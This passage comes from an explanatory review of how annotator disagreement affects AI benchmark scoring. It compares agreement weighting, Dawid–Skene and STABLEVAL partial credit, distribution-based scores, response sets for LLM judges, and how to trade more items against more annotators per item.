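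The number of votes for a label was only a rough guide to whether it was an error. Of the 100 labels ranked most suspicious by the four annotators' votes, 42 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random selection. Ranking by the votes of 100 crowdworkers on the same items did worse, with 35 errors. Most of the unpopular labels were therefore legitimate.

Asking annotators to judge their own labels again is the clearest way to tell legitimate labels from mistakes. Chew and colleagues propose adding a statistical check, which they tried on the same data. They modelled the chance that one annotator accepts another's label, and measured how much this chance varies between items, between judging annotators, and between pairs of annotators. If nearly all the variation is between items, some items are hard for everyone, and a single right answer is plausible. If particular pairs consistently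 accept each other's labels, annotators probably interpret the task in different but stable ways.

The variance was 0.94 between items, 1.16 between judging annotators and 0.23 between pairs. Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between people. The evidence is more mixed, because items varied nearly as much as judges, and some judges may just be stricter than others. With four annotators, these estimates are all imprecise. Chew and colleagues also caution that two people may agree consistently because they share a faulty shortcut.

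### Comparisons between close rivals

In preference benchmarks, agreement depends on which models' answers are compared. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts compare long reports that six AI systems wrote to answer research questions. Two experts judged each of 600 pairs. The table shows how often they agreed with each other, and how often the benchmark's automatic score agreed with the experts.

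| Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement of the automatic score with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Best, middling and worst | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |

The agreement figures for experts are all low partly because Hwang and colleagues count it as a disagreement when only one of two experts declares a tie. But the experts and their instructions were the same throughout, so agreement is probably lower on the best systems because those systems are close in quality.

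Weighting by agreement would discount the comparisons that separate close rivals, and this can reverse their order. Suppose that annotators prefer model A's answer to model B's 58% of the time, A's to C's 80% of the time and B's to C's 85% of the time, with the same split on every question. Without weights, A wins 69% of its votes on average and B wins 63.5%. Weighting by the majority margin gives the three comparisons weights of 0.16, 0.60 and 0.70. A then wins 75.4% of its weighted votes and B wins 77.0%. B takes the lead although annotators prefer A to B, because the ranking now depends mostly on how well each model does against C.

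Calculating agreement separately for each pair of models reveals this problem. If agreement falls as the two models' win rates approach 50%, low agreement mostly means the models are close. Rescaling the weights so that each pair keeps its original share of the total would prevent the reversal in this example, because the weights could then only shift emphasis between questions.

### Who the annotators are

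Overall agreement can also hide a consistent difference between groups. Suppose annotators label each of a benchmark's 1,000 chatbot answers safe or unsafe. One group makes up 80% of the annotators and another makes up 20%. Everyone agrees on 800 answers. On the other 200, everyone in the larger group says "safe" and everyone in the smaller group says "unsafe".

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
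| Correct on the 800 undisputed answers | 720 | 728 |
| Matches the larger group on the other 200 | 180 | 100 |
| Accuracy by the larger group's labels | 90.0% | 82.8% |
| Accuracy by the smaller group's labels | 74.0% | 82.8% |
| Accuracy with entropy weights | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy without the 200 disputed answers | 90.0% | 91.0% |

Model A is far less accurate for the smaller group than for the larger one, while model B is equally accurate for both. Plain accuracy against the majority label leaves out the smaller group's view. Agreement weighting also leaves it out, and largely removes the items on which the models treat the groups differently. By chance, about a third of five-person panels would include nobody from the smaller group, and their items would then get full weight.

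In this example, 68% of annotator pairs agree on the disputed answers overall, but everyone agrees within each group. A gap like this between overall and within-group agreement is the sign to look for. Finding it requires data on who the annotators are and enough annotators from each group. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) has both. In it, 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and Latino annotators agreed with one another significantly more than annotators of other ethnicities did. *GRASP* (2023) provides a framework for analysing such differences between groups and applies it to these conversations.

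Differences between demographic groups can be large enough to change safety labels. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated panels of annotators from different groups rating AI-generated images. South Asian, Latino and Black annotators flagged for bias 24 to 28 images that other groups had marked safe. Across the types of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men, and they also flagged most of the images that men did. If the two groups had differed only by chance, each would have flagged about as many images that the other missed.

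Ratings of a single item can't establish a difference between demographic groups. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes an AI-generated image for the prompt "A person with schizophrenia". Three of the groups it lists, all men, rated the image mostly harmless. Six others rated it completely harmful, but three of those groups were also men. Researchers need many such items to tell whether gender, age or ethnicity consistently affects the ratings.

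Agreement can also be low when annotators differ only in how strict they are, which doesn't lower correlation. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, examined 135 papers in which people evaluated computer-generated text, and found that most of the data fell below the usual thresholds for agreement. They attribute the low agreement to natural variation in how people use language, and recommend reporting correlation alongside agreement.

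Differences in strictness affect agreement weights most when different people rate different items. An item can then lose weight just because it got one strict annotator and one lenient one. Subtracting each annotator's average rating before measuring the spread removes this effect if items are assigned to annotators at random. If agreement rises sharply after the subtraction, strictness was a major cause of the disagreement. The subtraction doesn't help when annotators value different qualities. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, for example, one expert favored relevant and complete reports, while another put much more emphasis on citations.

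### Clear cases and important cases

Even if contested items have less reliable labels, giving them less weight changes what the score measures. In a two-class benchmark, for example, entropy weights nearly remove items with a 3–2 split, so the weighted score almost entirely measures performance on clear cases. Some users may want that, but people choosing a model to moderate online posts may care most about borderline posts, since many models can handle the obvious ones.

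Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, separate an item's importance from its noise. They analyse benchmarks as incentives: someone sets the weights of the items, and an AI developer then decides how much effort to spend on improving each result. For a single item, the best weight is

$$v = \frac{xw}{x+rs},$$

where $w$ is the item's importance to society, $x$ is how easily the developer can improve the result, $s$ is the variance of the result and $r$ is the developer's aversion to risk. Noise lowers the weight because a developer who dislikes risk demands a higher expected reward for effort that may not pay off.

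Under the formula, a noisy item can deserve more weight than a precise one if it is more important. Let $x$ and $r$ both be 1. An item with importance 1 and variance 0.25 gets a weight of 0.8, while one with importance 3 and variance 2 gets a weight of 1. If the second item's importance were also 1, its weight would be only 0.33. Weighting by agreement alone amounts to assuming that all items are equally important.

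In Haupt and colleagues' data, less noisy questions were not generally more important. They based importance on which work activities people want AI to take over or assist with, and estimated noise from repeated training runs of a small language model. Questions from MathQA, a mathematics benchmark, were among the least noisy. Yet for every mathematics question they rated for importance, some general-knowledge question was at least as important on both of their importance measures. They acknowledge that other definitions of importance could give a different result. Their noise estimates measure variation between training runs rather than annotator disagreement, so the formula can't determine how much less a contested item should count.

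In *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018) warned, after experiments with computer-generated questions, that focusing too much on reducing disagreement could reward text that is less like natural human language.

### The case for discounting contested items

Supporters of agreement weighting can reply that contested items also create bad incentives. If people can't agree on an answer, a model that matches the reference label may have learned only the quirks of the labelling process. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about whole datasets. It compared people with 13 models on 16 tasks from MTEB, the large benchmark for models that turn texts into lists of numbers. Overall, people scored 77.6 and the best model scored 80.1.

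Some of the models' largest leads over people were on tasks where people disagreed. One task was to choose the emotion in a short text, such as "I am feeling very indecisive and spontaneous". Two annotators agreed with a kappa of only 0.39 and matched the reference labels 45.8% of the time. El Assadi and colleagues report 87.1% for the best model, although they also report that number as its average over four classification tasks. On another task, sorting research papers by topic, people scored 49.2 and the best model 84.6, but the annotators' groupings agreed no better than chance. El Assadi and colleagues recommend revising or dropping tasks with a kappa below 0.4.

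The argument is plausible for the emotion task, where a model could hardly infer the "right" answer from the text alone if people can't. It is weaker for the research papers, whose reference labels come from an online archive's subject categories, not from votes. The annotators had to invent their own groups, so their disagreement shows that the papers can be sorted in several reasonable ways, but not that the archive's categories are arbitrary. Models also beat people on tasks with good agreement. The best model scored 96.4 at ordering English texts by relevance, while people scored 87.2, so a model's lead doesn't by itself show that the labels are flawed.

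The study offers little support for weighting individual items. It had two annotators for English tasks and one for other languages, with 20 to 50 items per task, and it reports agreement only for whole datasets. High agreement also doesn't prevent models from learning annotators' habits. If a program accepts summaries that are mostly correct, as the annotators in the faithfulness benchmarks seem to have done, agreement weights would help it most on the summaries where that habit is most common.

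A more direct test is to relabel the items, as in the audits described earlier. A model that has learned the quirks of the original labels should lose more of its score than other models. The test should include unanimous items as well as contested ones.

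## Scoring contested items without down-weighting them

Agreement weighting gives a contested item less influence, whatever the reason for the disagreement. Other methods keep every item at full weight and change either how they score models or which judgements the benchmark's builders collect. A statistical model of the annotators suits disagreement that comes from mistakes and from habits such as strictness. Scoring against the whole distribution of answers suits real differences of view. Collecting different data helps when the builders can't tell from the existing labels why annotators disagree, or when the main problem is an imprecise ranking.

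### Modelling the annotators

A majority vote gives every annotator the same say. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how each annotator errs. It describes annotator $r$ by a confusion matrix, which is a table of the probabilities

$$\pi_r[c,o] = P(\text{annotator } r \text{ answers } o \mid \text{the true label is } c).$$

The matrix distinguishes strict annotators from careless ones. Suppose correct and incorrect answers are equally common, and one annotator accepts 60% of the correct ones and 2% of the incorrect ones. An answer this annotator accepts has a 97% chance of being correct, while one they reject still has a 29% chance.

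If we knew everyone's matrix, Bayes' rule would give the probability that item $i$ has true label $c$:

$$\gamma_{ic} = \frac{\mu_c \prod_r \pi_r[c, y_{ir}]}{\sum_{c'} \mu_{c'} \prod_r \pi_r[c', y_{ir}]},$$

where $y_{ir}$ is the label from annotator $r$ and $\mu_c$ is how common label $c$ is overall. For example, two annotators who are right 60% of the time accept an answer, and a third who is right 95% of the time rejects it. With equally common labels, the products are 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018 for "correct" and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152 for "incorrect". The answer is therefore correct with a probability of only 11%, although it won the vote.

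Nobody knows the matrices or the true labels, so the method estimates both. It gets a first set of matrices by comparing each annotator's answers with the majority labels. It then uses the matrices to calculate $\gamma$ for every item, and uses $\gamma$ to improve the matrices. In this update, an item that is correct with a probability of 70% counts as 0.7 of a correct item and 0.3 of an incorrect one. The method repeats these two steps until the fit to the observed labels stops improving.

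The usual version ends by choosing the most probable label for each item. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, keep the probabilities instead and give partial credit,

$$\text{credit}(i) = \sum_c \gamma_{ic}\, v(c),$$

where $v(c)$ might be 0 for an incorrect answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 1 for a correct one. If the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the answer earns 0.65. In their setting, each item is one model's answer to one prompt, and a model's score is its average credit. A doubtful answer earns middling credit but still counts in full.

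Partial credit has a different effect when all the models answer the same items and we score them against reference labels. A model would then earn the probability that its chosen label is the true one. With two classes, if the more probable label has probability $\gamma$, a model that chooses it earns $2\gamma - 1$ more than a model that doesn't. Partial credit therefore ranks the models in the same order as accuracy weighted by $2\gamma - 1$, the weight derived earlier for labels that are right with probability $\gamma$. It is then a form of down-weighting, but its weights depend on who voted as well as how the votes split.

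### How well STABLEVAL works

Bonagiri and colleagues tested STABLEVAL on four datasets. They repeatedly drew subsets of the annotators and ranked the systems again each time. The last three columns show the standard deviation of each system's rank, averaged over the systems, so lower values mean more stable rankings.

| Dataset | Systems | Annotators | Unanimous items | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
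|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 65 | 16.6% | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in conversations) | 2 | 8 | 78.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (factual accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 169 | 65.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 69.2% | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

STABLEVAL had the most stable ranking on MT-Bench, where annotators disagreed most. With all the annotators included, however, it ranked the six models in the same order as the majority vote. It mainly raised scores, most of all for two of the weaker models. Vicuna-13B's score, for example, rose from 0.48 to 0.62.

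MT-Bench's annotators compared pairs of answers, and Bonagiri and colleagues converted the wins, ties and losses into "correct", "partial" and "incorrect" labels. Each answer received about seven labels from comparisons with different rivals. An answer can beat a weak rival and lose to a strong one without any annotators disagreeing, but the method can only treat the difference as annotator error. The ranking depends little on the conversion. Across six versions of the conversion, only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo swapped places, and only when a tie counted as a win.

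ConvAbuse and QAGS provide almost no test, because each has only two systems, and their scores are very different. On MSLR, STABLEVAL was slightly less stable than the majority vote. MSLR has 78 annotations of 39 summaries, too few to estimate any annotator's confusion matrix well.

On real data, Bonagiri and colleagues could measure stability but not accuracy, because nobody knows the true order of the systems. They tested accuracy in simulations. With 40% of the annotators adversarial, the majority vote still put 98.8% of pairs of systems in the right order, compared with 99.7% for Dawid–Skene and 99.8% for STABLEVAL. When the systems were close in quality, the figures were 96.9%, 97.6% and 97.6%.

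The methods differed more in the scores than in the ranking, as we would expect if bad labels shrink the gaps between systems without favouring any of them. With 40% adversarial annotators, the typical error in a system's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 for the majority vote, 0.06 for Dawid–Skene and 0.07 for STABLEVAL. With only three labels per item, STABLEVAL's scores were less accurate than the majority vote's. In the simulations that varied the number of labels, STABLEVAL and Dawid–Skene were equally stable to three decimal places, so partial credit did not improve stability there.

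### When annotators are not independent

Both methods assume that annotators' errors are independent given the true label. When annotators share mistakes, this assumption fails and the methods can make matters worse. Suppose most annotators accept any summary that is mostly correct, as those in the faithfulness benchmarks seem to have done. The estimated true label would then be "faithful", and the few careful annotators would appear too strict and lose influence. Only relabelling helps when most annotators are wrong. A minority group with a consistent view of its own loses influence in the same way, and Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that such models can obscure genuine minority perspectives.

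The methods also assume that every item has one true label, so partial credit reflects uncertainty about that label rather than lasting disagreement among annotators. Suppose every annotator is right 80% of the time and the two labels are equally common. After a 3–2 vote, the majority label has an 80% probability of being correct. If 50 annotators split 30–20, the odds in favour of the majority label are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. The split is still 60–40, but the minority label now gets almost no partial credit.

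*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that each comparison between two answers has a single true label. In its model, each comparison has its own probabilities for "A is better", "tie" and "B is better". Each annotator draws a private verdict from those probabilities, then reports it with errors that follow a personal confusion matrix. An evenly divided panel can therefore mean that the item is ambiguous rather than that the annotators are unreliable.

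The model also includes AI judges, which often favour the answer in a particular position. Presenting each pair in both orders separates this bias from the judge's preference. Suppose a judge's odds in favour of A are 4 to 1 when A comes first and even when A comes second. If coming first multiplies either answer's odds by the same factor, that factor is 2, and the judge prefers A by 2 to 1. On SummEval's summaries, the model detected order effects and distinguished experts from crowdworkers without using labels for the two groups. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the model ranks systems more accurately.

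### Scoring against the distribution of answers

If people really do hold different views, a model can earn credit for predicting how they divide. The benchmark then keeps the share of annotators who chose each answer and compares it with the probabilities that the model assigns. A common measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a human distribution $P$ and a model's distribution $Q$ it is

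$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_c P_c \log_2 \frac{P_c}{Q_c}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The table shows it for three models on two items, one where annotators split 60–40 and one where they all agreed.

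| Model's probabilities | Matches the majority? | Divergence on the 60–40 item | Divergence on the unanimous item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | Yes | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 60–40 | Yes | 0 | 0.24 |
| 40–60 | No | 0.03 | 0.40 |

On the contested item, the third model scores better than the first, even though it favours the minority's answer, because its prediction is closer to the true split. Accuracy would give the first model full credit and the third none. On the unanimous item, the divergence rewards confidence, as accuracy does.

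The observed shares are noisy. If the population is divided 60–40 and five annotators vote, even a model that predicts exactly 60–40 has an average divergence of about 0.05 from the observed shares. With 20 annotators, this falls to about 0.01.

Kullback–Leibler divergence from the annotators to the model, $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, is less sensitive to small panels. It ranks models in the same order as the average logarithm of the probability they gave to each annotator's answer. Chance differences between votes don't favour any model on average, even with one vote per item. But a single vote for an answer to which the model gave zero probability makes the divergence infinite, so the probabilities need smoothing.

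### Sentence similarity as an early case

Wang and colleagues made the case for this approach in 2023, in the sentence similarity study that collected the ratings for the canoe sentences. They had four professional annotators rate 14,951 pairs of Chinese sentences from 0 to 5. On 40% of the pairs, the ratings had a standard deviation above 0.5. To see whether more annotators would settle such cases, they collected 15 more ratings for each of 100 contested pairs and 100 others. Four ratings were enough for the uncontested pairs, but on the contested pairs the mean and spread kept shifting until there were about 15 annotators, and the spread stayed large even then.

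Wang and colleagues argue that models should predict the distribution of ratings instead of the mean. A bell curve did not always describe that distribution well, since about 11% of contested pairs in a held-out set had a substantial second peak.

Their results also show how much the ranking can depend on the choice of score. Two of the models they tested, both small by current standards, compare as follows on the contested pairs.

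| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the mean rating | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better) | 5.40 | 0.56 |
| Average predicted standard deviation (annotators: 0.56) | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Correlation of predicted with actual spread | 0.24 | −0.05 |

Model 1 predicts the mean rating much better, but model 2 does far better on divergence. The last two rows show why. Model 2 predicts about the right amount of disagreement on average, but can't predict which pairs people disagree about. Model 1 is slightly better at that, but scores worse on divergence because it is overconfident everywhere. A model can therefore do well on divergence just by predicting roughly the average level of disagreement for every item. Reporting the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement alongside the divergence would reveal this.

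Scoring against the distribution also treats every vote as a legitimate opinion. Where annotators can review their own labels, as in VariErr, the builders should remove any labels that nobody defends before calculating each label's share of the votes.

### When one annotator would accept several ratings

A distribution of votes can mislead even if no annotator makes a mistake. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where an annotator considers more than one rating reasonable because the instructions are vague or context is missing. Most benchmarks still force annotators to choose one rating, so the votes don't record that they found other ratings reasonable too.

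Suppose 40% of annotators find an online comment clearly toxic, 30% find it clearly not toxic, and 30% think both labels are reasonable. If the last group splits evenly, the vote is 55–45 for "toxic". A second comment that 55% find clearly toxic and 45% find clearly not toxic gets the same vote. But 70% of annotators would accept "toxic" for the first comment, and only 55% would for the second. A platform that removes whatever at least 60% of people could reasonably call toxic should therefore remove only the first. No score based on the votes alone can distinguish the two comments, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Elangovan and colleagues proposed for evaluating AI judges.

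This matters for ranking AI judges because a judge may settle doubtful cases differently from people. Suppose an AI judge finds the same labels reasonable as the annotators do, and equally often. When both labels seem reasonable for the first comment, the annotators choose "not toxic" and the judge chooses "toxic". Then 40% of the annotators' votes are "toxic", compared with 70% of the judge's, so the judge appears to be wrong.

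Guerdan and colleagues propose asking annotators and judges for a response set, meaning every rating that could reasonably apply. For each rating, they calculate how often people include it and how often the judge does. The judge's error is the sum of the squared differences between these frequencies, and in the example it is zero.

They compared this score with the usual ones on 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models. They used each score to choose a judge, then measured how well that judge filtered content or estimated how common a property was. Judges chosen using scores based on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

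In an earlier version of the study, which tested eight judges, Mistral Small made the toxicity filtering decisions most consistent with people's but ranked seventh on forced choices. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first on forced choices, but its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. In a task about the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one forced-choice score, but its estimate of the share of fluent summaries was 28 percentage points further off than the best judge's. On some tasks, such as one on language inference, the same judge ranked first on both the usual score and the response-set score.

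The human response sets in these experiments are partly hypothetical. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed a probability that someone who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this probability over the range they had measured for the AI judges, which was 0.10 to 0.53 for fluency. The experiments therefore show how badly forced choices can mislead if people resemble the judges in this respect, but not how often forced choices mislead in practice.

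Guerdan and colleagues used both forced-choice and response-set ratings for only 100 items to estimate how raters resolve doubtful cases when forced to choose. The judges selected using this estimate were almost as good as those selected with full response sets. If only forced choices are available, the researchers recommend Kullback–Leibler divergence from the annotators to the judge, which did nearly as well as response sets as long as the assumed probability stayed below about 0.2 to 0.3.

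They suggest it would be better still to add a "maybe" option and tell annotators to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons between two answers, where a forced choice hides ties. A 60–40 vote could come from a population in which nobody sees a tie, or from one in which half the people see a tie, 30% prefer the first answer and 20% prefer the second.

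### More items or more annotators

Benchmark builders with a fixed budget have to choose between more items and more annotators per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes Google's simulations of this choice. The simulator imitates real datasets on subjects such as toxicity, chatbot safety and offensive language, and compares two models designed to differ in quality. The researchers varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and annotators per item from 1 to 500, and recorded when the difference between the models became statistically significant.

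The best balance between the number of items and the number of annotators per item depended on the score. For accuracy against the majority vote, adding items generally helped more than adding annotators. For scores that reflect the range of opinion, adding annotators helped more, and reliable results often required more than 10 per item. With the right balance, about 1,000 annotations in total could be enough, such as 1,000 items with one annotator each or 50 items with 20 each.

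The figure of 1,000 can't apply to every leaderboard, because the number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the models. In the earlier example of two models one point apart, the wrong model often came out ahead even with 1,500 noisy labels.

A short calculation shows why the score matters. Suppose a score is an average over individual votes, and let $\tau^2$ again be the variance of the true gap between two models from item to item and $v$ the variance that a single vote adds. With $k$ votes in total and $m$ per item, there are $k/m$ items, and the variance of the measured gap is

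$$\frac{\tau^2 + v/m}{k/m} = \frac{m\tau^2 + v}{k}.$$

This is lowest when $m = 1$. The average log probability of the votes is such a score, so we can use it to compare predicted distributions even when each item has only one vote.

Scores that compare a model's predictions with the observed shares on each item behave differently. Total variation distance, for example, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. If one annotator votes on an item that divides people 60–40, the observed shares are 100–0 or 0–100. A model that correctly predicts 60–40 is 0.48 away on average, while a model that puts all its probability on the majority answer is only 0.40 away. Correcting this wrong result requires more annotators per item, since adding items would only make it more certain.

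The theorem of Dorner and Hardt described earlier shows that one label per item is still best for comparing two binary classifiers, even though the majority vote is also not an average over votes. They conjecture that this result also holds for small budgets, and found no exception in a search of more than four billion parameter combinations. Whether it holds for more than two classes is an open question.

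The theorem requires that each label is more likely right than wrong and that unlabelled items cost almost nothing. Labels must also be at least as accurate on the items that only the better model gets right as on those that only the worse model gets right, and repeated labels must not improve accuracy much more on the first group than on the second. The first of these conditions on the two groups fails if the worse model has learned the annotators' mistakes, and repeated labels can then correct the ranking. In the earlier example of such a reversal, only the better model was right on 10% of the items and only the worse one on 8%. If labels are 80% accurate on the first group and 95% on the second, the better model trails by an expected 1.2 points with single labels but leads by 0.9 with the majority of five independent labels.

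Repeated labels are worthwhile when items are expensive. By a rough calculation for two models with similar performance, if labels are 80% accurate, three labels per item are better than one when a new item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. If labels are 95% accurate, the item has to cost about nine times as much as a label. Expert-written questions can easily exceed these thresholds, but sentences copied from the web rarely will.

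With only one label per item, evaluators cannot measure disagreement or use overlapping labels to estimate confusion matrices. Dorner and Hardt therefore recommend first collecting several labels per item for a small sample, using them to improve the instructions and the choice of annotators, and then collecting one label per item for a large test set.

### Which score suits which disagreement

| Source of disagreement | Suitable score | Data needed |
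|---|---|---|
| Occasional slips | Plain accuracy | One label on each of as many items as possible |
| Annotators who differ in care or strictness | Expected credit from estimated confusion matrices | Several labels per item, annotators' identities and many labels from each annotator |
| Real differences of view | Divergence from the distribution of answers | Often 10 to 20 annotators per item, or fewer with the log probability of each vote |
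| Several ratings that one person finds reasonable | Squared error between response sets | Every rating that could apply, on at least a sample of items, or a "maybe" option |
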